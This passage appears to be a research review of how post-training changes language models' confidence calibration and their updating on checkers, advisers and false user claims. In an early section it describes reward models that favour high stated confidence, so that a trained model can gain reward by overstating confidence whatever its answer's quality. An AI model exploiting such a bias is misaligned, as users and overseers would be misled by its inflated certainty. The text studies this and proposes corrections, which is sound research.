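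When two responses differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, for both the better and the worse responses. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse response much more often than they did without any scores. A language model trained against such a reward model can get a higher reward by stating more confidence, whether or not its answer is good.

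On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the stated confidence of two model pairs varied over a range of values before preference training (the SFT versions) but was mostly at the top of the scale afterwards (the PPO and DPO versions).

They write that ordinary PPO also worsens calibration, but in their own table for Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, with the model either answering directly or reasoning first). Accuracy rose in all nine, and it fell in two of the three where the ECE increased. Accuracy plus ECE, an estimate of average confidence for an overconfident model, went up in all twelve. PPO therefore seems to have made the model more confident in every comparison, and the ECE fell wherever accuracy increased by more than confidence did.

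PPO hardly changed Mistral-7B's accuracy, so this model gives a rough check on whether PPO affects calibration apart from accuracy. On GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five of six comparisons, by at most 0.014. It did not rise in the comparison with the largest accuracy gain.

These PPO runs used prompts that didn't ask for a confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect stated confidence. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask. On CommonsenseQA with reasoning, that version of Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.265, against 0.193 for the SFT model, and its accuracy was only one point higher. When it answered GSM8K problems directly, it solved 10.5% of them and had an ECE of 0.895. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so it must have stated full confidence almost every time. This is the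 clearest sign in the paper that a biased reward model can damage stated confidence, although Leng and colleagues attribute part of this version's weaker performance to the repeated confidence prompt.

They propose two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model, using copies of each response with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. For the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

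$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

which teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It first removes the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores the bare response to get $\hat r$. It then compares this with a running average $\Delta r$ of recent rewards:

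$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5)$$

The weight $w$ is 2. If the average is 1, a good response with $\hat r = 2$ receives 2.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and 1.2 if it is 10%. A bad response with $\hat r = 0$ receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

Both corrections helped. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 76% and 77%, so it can't explain the fall. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model had mainly learned to state lower confidence overall, without getting better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Both methods measure quality by the reward model's score and don't use correct answers, which may be why they did little for GSM8K problems answered directly. On those problems, the PPO-C model had an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of 0.80.

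### Comparisons that separate the training stages

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare models trained in different ways from the same starting point. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) follows one line of models from Mistral-7B through SFT to DPO. It measures semantic calibration, which is based on the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning, regardless of wording. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This matches the theory that the loss used in pretraining and SFT favours calibrated probabilities and the DPO loss doesn't.

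The same paper reports that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer are remarkably well calibrated. An ECE of 0.65 for a 3B base model on GSM8K does not necessarily contradict this, because the theory predicts calibration only when the model answers without reasoning first, and GSM8K problems usually call for several steps.

Xie and colleagues at Amazon trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Averaged over seven tasks, the ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with GRPO. The AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with SFT,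 barely changed with GRPO, and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

The paper attributes the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to a mechanical effect of higher accuracy. On GSM8K, an especially clear case, DPO lowered the ECE from 0.069 to 0.047 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629, so the model's confidence became much less useful for finding errors even though the model looked better calibrated.

That explanation doesn't fit the TriviaQA results, though. DPO lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%, yet the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 and the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851. GRPO also improved both measures while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. The improvements probably came from the training data, which, unlike most preference datasets, included the question "Is this answer correct?" for all seven tasks. The preferences and rewards therefore presumably favoured accurate judgments of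 the model's own answers.

Sharpened confidence also makes it harder to control when a model searches for information. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the lookup rate from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to set how often the model searched.

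Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT with RLVR, again using GRPO, on three sizes of Qwen3. RLVR rewards correct answers rather than preferred ones, so it tests whether a more accurate reward fixes the problem. For the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, RLVR raised accuracy from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.244. SFT raised accuracy by only one percentage point but lowered the ECE to 0.074. They attribute most of the fall in ECE under RLVR to the higher accuracy, since the model still gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

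To find the cause, they sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models and checked the probability of the final answer token. On CommonsenseQA, it exceeded 0.99 in at least 97.6% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence. Next, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the final token copies the conclusion, so its probability contains little information about whether the reasoning was sound.

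The SFT models learned to answer directly, so their token probabilities came before any reasoning, while those of the RLVR models came after it. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because part of the difference in ECE may reflect when the researchers measured confidence. The timing also matters for any study that reads token probabilities after a worked solution to a maths problem.

In at least one paper, ordinary preference training lowers the ECE slightly. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, reports an ECE of 0.112 after SFT and 0.101 after standard DPO. The Brier score fell from 0.211 to 0.198. Four other preference methods also had a lower ECE than SFT, at 0.102 to 0.108. DPO also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.3% to 58.7%. These results are weak evidence about the model's own calibration,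 because the confidences came from a separate verifier and, where available, a judge.

| Source | Model and task | Training step | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | Llama3-8B, GSM8K with reasoning | SFT to PPO | 55% → 74% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 0.514 → 0.523 |
| Leng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA, direct | SFT to PPO | 77% → 77% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 0.560 → 0.559 |
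| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Adding SFT | 78% → 82% | 0.163 → 0.034 | 0.806 → 0.879 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Adding GRPO | 78% → 81% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Adding DPO | 78% → 81% | 0.163 → 0.117 | 0.806 → 0.785 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | Adding SFT | 67% → 69% | 0.299 → 0.074 | — |
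| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | Adding RLVR | 67% → 74% | 0.299 → 0.244 | — |

The Qwen models in these comparisons had already been trained further after pretraining. Xie and colleagues note that theirs had gone through GRPO, so their result shows that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, but not how SFT would affect the calibration of a base model.

### When preference training improves calibration

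Preference training most easily improves calibration in a weak sense. If a model is overconfident and preference training raises its accuracy by more than its confidence, its ECE falls on that set of problems, as with Llama3-8B on GSM8K. A fall like this doesn't suggest that the model is better at recognizing its own errors, and ECE could rise instead on a harder set of problems.

Preference training could bring a more genuine improvement to a model that starts out underconfident. If a model gives 60% to answers that are right 80% of the time, some sharpening (pushing probabilities toward 0% or 100%) brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. Sharpening might have helped the pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. When asked whether an answer was true, without worked examples, these models gave poorly calibrated probabilities that were typically close to 50%. The right amount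 of sharpening depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and nothing in the standard objective makes training stop at that amount.

The case that preference training improves calibration is strongest when the preferences depend on whether the model's confidence was appropriate, as in PPO-M and probably in the DPO run on TriviaQA. Ordinary preference data doesn't depend on this, and the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence regardless of response quality. A later section covers rewards that score calibration directly.

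The evidence on token probabilities mostly contradicts the premise that preference training improves calibration. Preference training tends to make these probabilities more extreme, and when calibration improves for reasons other than accuracy, SFT is the more likely cause. The evidence on stated confidence is less settled, because few studies measure it before and after the preference stage alone. Cataneo's fall in ECE from 0.65 to 0.28 could come from accuracy, from SFT or from a real gain in self-assessment. Both Llama models are public, so anyone could narrow this down by running them on the same 500 problems and reporting accuracy, average confidence and AUROC alongside ECE.

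## How to measure a model's response to an outside signal

Even if post-training had improved the calibration of Cataneo's model, we couldn't infer how the model responds to a checker, because the two properties are logically independent. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of problems and always report 60% confidence. A checker then labels each answer "right" or "wrong", and is correct 80% of the time for right and wrong answers alike. Of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, and the checker labels 480 of these "right" and 120 "wrong". Of the 400 wrong answers, it labels 320 "wrong" and 80 "right". So 86% of the answers labeled "right" are right (480 of 560), compared with 27% of those labeled "wrong" (120 of 440).

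A model that ignores the checker keeps reporting 60%, while a model that updates correctly reports 86% or 27%, depending on the label. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The Brier score, which penalizes uninformative confidence, is 0.240 for the first model and 0.156 for the second.

Calculating calibration separately for each verdict reveals that the first model is miscalibrated. Its confidence is 26 points too low after a "right" verdict and 33 points too high after a "wrong" one. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers with each verdict, is 29 points.

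The same problems and the same checker allow several other combinations:

| Model | Confidence alone | After "right" | After "wrong" | ECE alone | Average gap by verdict | Brier score after verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the checker | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.240 |
| Updates correctly | 60% | 86% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Copies the checker's reliability | 60% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.160 |
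| Overreacts | 60% | 99% | 1% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| Overconfident, but moves by the right amount | 90% | 97% | 69% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.241 |

The first four models have the same perfect intrinsic calibration but respond to the checker in four different ways. The fifth is badly overconfident at first, but it changes its confidence by exactly the right amount after the verdict. Its Brier score after the verdict is almost the same as that of the model that ignores the checker, so researchers also have to measure confidence before the verdict to tell whether a model is overconfident or unresponsive.

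Copying does little harm here because the model's own confidence is the same for every answer. If its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, copying would lose that information.

### The ideal update

Bayes' rule works on the odds that an answer is right, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence before the verdict. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. For a checker with reliability $r$, this ratio is $r/(1-r)$ after a "right" verdict and the inverse after a "wrong" one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

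$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + s\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here $p'$ is the final confidence, and $s$ is +1 for a "right" verdict and −1 for a "wrong" one. The strength of the signal is $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, which is 0 for a checker with 50% reliability, 1.39 for one with 80% and 4.60 for one with 99%.

A model that is 70% confident in an answer has log-odds of 0.85. After a contrary verdict from an 80% reliable checker, its log-odds should fall to 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, or 37% confidence. After a supporting verdict, they should rise to 2.23, or 90% confidence.

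*An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) measures the size of an update by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because independent evidence then adds the same amount whatever came before it. This isn't true of percentage points, since a signal that lowers a probability from 70% to 37% would lower one of 99% only to 96%. A model whose probability changes by only a few percentage points may therefore have updated fully.

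The formula assumes that the checker errs equally often on right and wrong answers, but real checkers may not. A checker that approves 98% of right answers but catches only half of the wrong ones would be correct on 79% of the 1,000 answers above. It rarely rejects a right answer, so its "wrong" verdict should lower a confidence of 60% to 6%, while its "right" verdict should raise that confidence only to 75%. An experimenter who used 79% reliability for both verdicts would instead expect 29% and 85%, and would mark a perfect response as an error.

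It also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose the model is right on 75% of two-option questions and the checker on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 60% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 70%, the 92% falls to 82%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allows for such overlap in a sequence of signals by estimating the strength of each signal given the earlier evidence.

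The strength of advice also depends on the number of options, $K$. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) shows that if an adviser is right with probability $r$ and its errors fall evenly on the wrong options, its advice adds $\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log(K-1)$ to the log-odds of the option it names over any other. Advice that is right 55% of the time on four-option questions has a strength of 1.30, almost as much as advice that is right 80% of the time on two-option questions.

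### Estimating the two weights

A regression can compare a real model with this ideal. Writing $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds of $p$, researchers can fit

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = \alpha + \beta_{\text{prior}}\operatorname{logit}(p) + \beta_{\text{signal}}\;s\operatorname{logit}(r)$$

to many answers with different prior confidences and signals of different reliability. The ideal observer has an intercept of 0 and two slopes of 1. A model that ignores the signal has slopes of 1 and 0, and one that copies it has slopes of 0 and 1. A signal slope of 2 means that the model treats a checker with 80% reliability as if two such checkers had agreed independently, which is equivalent to one with 94%.

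Economists fit this kind of regression to people's judgments. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) credits Grether (1980) with giving prior odds and evidence separate weights. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) identifies a prior weight below 1 with base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people saw a series of clues and reported their belief after each one. The slope on their previous belief was below 1 and the slope on the clues was above the Bayesian value, so they underweighted old evidence and overreacted to new evidence.

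Language models seem to underweight their priors too. Kawada and Kellis recorded the probabilities that models gave to possible answers before and after a tool or a user proposed one of them. On arithmetic problems, the prior slope was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a tool reported the same value.

A low prior slope can look like an overreaction to criticism. Suppose a model has a prior slope of 0.4 and the ideal signal slope of 1. If its confidence starts at 90% and it receives a contrary verdict that is 80% reliable, its confidence falls to 38%, when the ideal is 69%. That is 2.5 times the ideal drop, although the model gave the verdict the right weight. A supporting verdict would raise its confidence by less than one point, when the ideal rise is seven. Researchers who compare only total changes would conclude that the model is oversensitive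 to criticism and barely responsive to support.

Several practical problems affect the slopes. If a model's confidence varies between runs, a single reading is a noisy measure of its prior, and noise in a predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero. Averaging several readings reduces this bias. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to cap it, and the choice of cap can change the result. Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) handled this in *BayesBench* by asking each question several times with the options in rotated positions and combining the answers.

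Confidence must also be measured the same way before and after the signal. If the first figure is a token probability and the second is a stated percentage, part of the difference between them comes from the change of measure. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) questions whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, based on an experiment in which models could abstain.

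### The wording of the signal and the question

Even a careful regression measures the response to only one way of presenting the signal. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models about a coin with an unknown chance of heads. They first gave a model some evidence, then added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. They used the ratio of the slopes on old and new evidence to work out how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The ratio is useful because it stays the same if the model squeezes all its estimates towards the middle.

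An ideal observer would give a list of 64 coin tosses and a summary of its heads and tails the same weight, 64 tosses. The nine models gave the list the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added them up, and both forms then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

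The wording of the question also affected the measured response. In one condition, the prompt gave a source's report of the coin's chance of heads. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise the reported figure after sixteen new tosses. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which has the same correct answer, it gave the reported figure as much weight as 54 tosses.

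This makes it harder to interpret a low ρ measured with one casual question, as in Cataneo's experiment. The low value may reflect the model's response to that question more than any general resistance to correction. A sound comparison of two models needs to test both on the same set of several wordings.

### When nobody states the reliability

The ideal update depends on the hint's reliability, $r$, so there is no single correct response when $r$ is unstated. If a model is 90% confident and a checker calls its answer wrong, its final confidence should be 90% if the checker is guessing, 69% if the checker is right 80% of the time, and 8% if it is right 99% of the time. Researchers can't call a final confidence in this range an error unless they know what the model should have assumed about the checker.

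A model could reasonably treat a checker as equally likely to be 80% reliable or guessing. The average reliability is then 65%, and a contrary verdict should lower the model's confidence from 90% to 83%. A small change may therefore reflect a low estimate of an unknown source's reliability.

We can't infer the reliability from responses to Cataneo's hints unless we know what the model would have claimed without them. If we treat a hint of 25% as a "wrong" verdict, the Instruct model's average response of 65% fits a reliability of 50% if the model would have claimed 65% without the hint, about 66% if it would have claimed 78%, and about 91% if it would have claimed 95%.

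A numerical hint is also ambiguous about what the number represents. "25%" could be the checker's final judgement after considering everything, including the model's solution, in which case the model should copy it. It could also be a separate piece of evidence, which the model should combine with its own rather than copy.

When a prompt doesn't state how reliable a signal is, researchers can still calculate the reliability a model seems to assume. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) does this with a game in which a model has to work out which of two urns a chip came from. A simulated reporter draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't give that figure. When 70% of an urn's chips match its colour, a report should shift the log-odds by 0.85 if the reporter is always truthful, by 0.49 if it is truthful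 80% of the time, and by 0 if it announces colours at random. The size of a model's shift shows how much it seems to trust the reporter, but not whether that trust is reasonable, since nothing in the prompt supports one level of reliability over another.

Experimenters can define the correct response to a checker by stating its reliability or showing its record. If the prompt shows that the checker was right on eight of ten earlier answers, and every reliability was equally likely beforehand, its estimated reliability is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. A model may not use a reliability it is given, however. Li and colleagues described their source's past reports as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal observer would discount the less accurate source from the start and drop its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they examined in most detail, only Qwen3-32B did both.

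### Why simpler measures mislead

Rank correlation between the hint and the response, which Cataneo used, rewards copying. A model that repeats every hint scores 1, while an ideal observer scores lower because it also takes its own confidence into account. For example, suppose a model's own confidence is 30% or 90%, and a checker supplies independent evidence of 40% or 60%. The four ideal responses are 22%, 39%, 86% and 93%, and their rank correlation with the checker's figures is only 0.45. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a model that reported 70% after every 25% hint and 71% after every 95% hint would score 1.

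Psychologists who study advice often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. This scale works for quantities such as a city's population, where a good final estimate usually lies between the first estimate and the advice. For confidence in a yes-or-no fact, the weight has no fixed ideal value. If we count a contrary verdict of 80% reliability as advice to report 20%, an ideal observer who starts at 70% has a weight of 0.66. If the verdict supports the answer, so that the advice is 80%, the same observer moves to 90% and has a weight of 2.0, because two independent sources that agree justify more confidence than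 either alone. The weight is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

The answer-flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge, is popular because it requires no confidence scores. However, a drop in confidence from 95% to 55% counts as no response, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a complete one. On two-option questions, an ideal observer switches exactly when the adviser's reliability exceeds its own confidence, so the right flip rate depends on the model's initial confidence. Models also change their answers without new information. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), merely asking a model to reconsider was enough, and the wording of the request affected how many answers changed. Any flip rate therefore needs a control condition without a signal.

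Asking a model to rate its confidence can change the flip rate. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested models over several rounds of persuasion, with and without a request to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. On LatentHatred, a hate-speech dataset, the request made Llama 3.2-3B up to 38 percentage points more likely to keep its answer and a Qwen model up to 67 points less likely. Researchers should therefore ask for confidence in every condition or in none.

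Context-following rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer agrees with a text in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training. A model that agrees with every document gets a perfect score. Kawada and Kellis avoid this problem by measuring how often a model adopts correct proposals and how often it adopts incorrect ones. They also ask the model in a separate trial whether the proposal is valid. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposal in the separate trial still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence, which a context-following rate would count as success.

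Distance from the ideal observer is a better target, provided that it is signed to show whether a model responds too little or too much. Samanta and colleagues asked seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to predict the next flip after each of 100 coin flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The average absolute error could be the same in both cases.

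### An experiment with stated reliability

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe the most detailed design in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They used the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, and corrected these probabilities with a temperature of 3.3, fitted on 40,000 other questions. On those questions, the model was right 75.6% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 after the correction.

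In a second prompt, the researchers told Gemma that another language model had also answered the question, and gave that model's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. The other model's answer either agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was replaced with "xx". The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers tested every question in all 36 resulting conditions. The version with both answers hidden is a control because it contains no new information. This control wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their first answers.

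Kumaran and colleagues then calculated what an ideal observer would conclude from Gemma's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. With Gemma's first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice an average of 1.10 times as much. In the control condition, final confidence differed from the ideal by an average of 0.001.

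The ratio of 2.58 is hard to interpret on its own. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time contradicts an answer held with 99% confidence, the ideal drop in confidence is half a percentage point, so a drop of ten points gives a ratio of about 20. If the adviser is right only half the time, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. An average of such ratios can depend heavily on a few very confident answers.

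Measuring the confidence level at which Gemma changed its mind avoids this problem. An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's own confidence. When opposing advice had a stated accuracy of 60%, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 92%. With a stated accuracy of 70%, the threshold was 96%. When the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, the threshold was still 77%, although such advice should have no effect.

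If Gemma gave its prior full weight, the three thresholds imply advice strengths of about 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2 on the log-odds scale, compared with ideal values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Gemma seems to have lowered its confidence after any contradiction, whatever the advice's stated accuracy, and also overweighted that accuracy. A single signal slope would combine these two effects, so the regression should include separate intercepts and slopes for supporting and opposing signals.

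A low prior slope doesn't explain the pattern well. It would have pulled confident answers towards 50% in the control condition and made supporting advice look underweighted, and neither happened.

Two other models behaved similarly when their first answer was hidden. In the table's last three columns, a negative number means that final confidence in the first answer was lower than the ideal observer's.

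| Model | Opposing advice, change relative to ideal | Supporting advice, change relative to ideal | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown | No advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | −0.300 | +0.086 | +0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.338 | +0.007 | +0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.312 | −0.250 | +0.136 |

DeepSeek 7B, which answered questions about divisibility instead, couldn't use the advice at all. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47% of cases) than when the adviser disagreed (34%). A single flip rate for both cases would have made the model look responsive.

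### The effect of seeing its own answer

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when it wasn't shown that answer and 13.1% of the time when it was, averaged over all kinds of advice. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 85% and 39%. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

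They tested three explanations. To check whether the model copies the visible answer, they asked it to pick the even number from a pair and displayed a wrong answer as its own. The model rejected that answer 74.5% of the time, which rules out blind copying. The bias also persisted when the questions concerned invented cities whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt, which counts against the explanation that the model trusts text in the prompt more than knowledge from training. Finally, they attributed the visible answer to another language model, and the bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of its answers when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect seems to depend on the model taking the answer to be its own.

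This bias can hide an overreaction to criticism. When Gemma 3 27B received opposing advice and could see its first answer, its final confidence was within 0.01 of the ideal on average, because the boost from seeing its own answer offset the excessive drop from the advice. A researcher who tested only this condition, which is the closest to an ordinary chat, would have concluded that the model updates almost perfectly. Subtracting the boost showed that the 12B model overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0.

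The same boost could make a model look unresponsive in Cataneo's design, where the question about confidence presumably followed the model's own worked solution. Attributing the solution to someone else would show how much of the resistance comes from the boost.

### What the advice experiment leaves open

The adviser in these trials was fictional. At every stated accuracy, each question appeared once with advice supporting Gemma's first answer and once with advice opposing it, so about half of the advice was right, whether the prompt claimed 50% or 100%. Opposing advice was right only when Gemma's first answer was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. The experiment can therefore show whether Gemma's changes were consistent with the stated accuracy, but not whether they made its confidence more accurate. Testing that would require advice that is right as often as the prompt claims.

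The prompt also described the adviser as trained on "exactly the same dataset", which suggests that it would share some of Gemma's mistakes. The ideal observer in the analysis was based on the assumption that their mistakes were independent. If Gemma had discounted supporting advice because of shared mistakes, this sensible response would have been measured as underweighting.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint, which did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. The preprint suggests that RLHF may have made the models too deferential to contrary advice, but leaves testing models without RLHF to future work. Cataneo blames the same kind of training for making models not deferential enough.

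## How base and post-trained models differ in their response to signals

Compared with their base versions, post-trained models mostly accept fewer false statements from users, but they react more strongly when the prompt states a base rate, meaning how common an outcome is. A weaker response is an improvement when a user makes a false claim about a fact the model knows, but the model should use a base rate if the figure is true.

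### False assertions

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how models respond when a user says something false. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, a question set based on Wikidata, and replaced each right answer with a wrong one, as in "London is the capital of France". They phrased each false claim in 19 ways, which included expressions of certainty or doubt ("definitely", "might be"), citations of a source such as the World Factbook, commands ("Remember that..."), and wording addressed to a child. The benchmark, EoBench, contains about 66,000 statements.

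After each statement, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true claim and one about the false claim. A model follows the context if it rejects Paris and accepts London, and it follows its memory if it does the reverse. Du and colleagues calculate the context-following rate from the number of times each happens, $C$ and $M$:

$$\mathrm{CFR} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

Inconsistent answers, such as "yes" to both questions, don't count towards the rate. For each model, Du and colleagues removed the facts it got wrong when the prompt contained no false statement. They also excluded two of the 18 models because they knew fewer than 10% of the facts, which left 16 for the analysis.

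Most base models followed the false claims at least as often as their post-trained versions did. The gap was particularly large for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose post-trained version had a context-following rate 18.1 percentage points higher than its base version, averaged over the phrasings. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B followed claims phrased with certainty or doubt much more often than the Instruct version did, but followed claims attributed to a source much less often.

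The EoBench result shows that post-training made Llama-3.2-3B, the model in Cataneo's experiment, less responsive to at least one kind of statement in the prompt. This is relevant to the comparison missing from Cataneo's table, but the tasks are quite different. In EoBench the model answers yes or no to a question about a fact it already knows, whereas Cataneo asked it for a numerical confidence in its own solution to a maths problem.

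A lower context-following rate is mostly an improvement here, because the model is right about the capital of France and the user is wrong. But in some of the 19 phrasings, the user doesn't assert the false claim. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a reasonable answer. Sarcasm ("Oh sure, everyone knows...") implies the opposite of the literal claim. An average over all the phrasings therefore includes cases where following the context isn't clearly a mistake.

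The larger limitation is that every claim in EoBench is false. Suppose a base model accepts 60% of a user's statements, whether they are true or not. One post-trained version accepts 20% of both true and false statements, while another accepts 20% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. Both would score similarly on EoBench, even though the first has become less responsive to all statements and the second has become better at telling true from false. The filter on prior knowledge makes this worse, since it removes the cases in which a user could have corrected the model. Kawada and Kellis's separate rates for correct and incorrect proposals would avoid the problem, but they didn't set out to compare base and post-trained versions.

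The two rates in a pair may also cover different facts, because Du and colleagues kept only the facts that each model knew. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in how well known the facts are.

Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lowers the rate because it trains models to pay more attention to instructions and examples in the prompt. But more attention to the prompt would seem to raise the rate, unless models also learn to treat instructions differently from claims. Commands were among the most persuasive phrasings, along with formal language, appeals to authority and a tone suited to children. The least persuasive included "My brother believes..." and "might be". These rankings combine base and post-trained models, so they don't show whether post-training increased the difference between commands and plain claims. They do show that Cataneo's Instruct model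 isn't unusual in responding more to an order than to milder wording.

A simpler explanation is the mix of examples in the training data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples whose answers depend on context in the prompt are rare in three instruction-tuning datasets. This fits its hypothesis that models learn from such data to give the user's text less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) similarly argues that training a model to answer directly from a question encourages it to rely on what it remembers. Both papers study SFT, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If they are right, a model can lose some responsiveness before preference training begins.

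### How stable a model's beliefs are

A second comparison uses the models' internal states instead of their answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe estimates the probability that the model represents a statement as true, false or neither. If "true" is the most probable of the three, the statement counts as one of the model's beliefs.

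Stability measures how well a belief holds up alongside other statements that the model doesn't reject. With $X$ for the set of those other statements and $t$ for a threshold, the stability of a belief $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{|X|}$$

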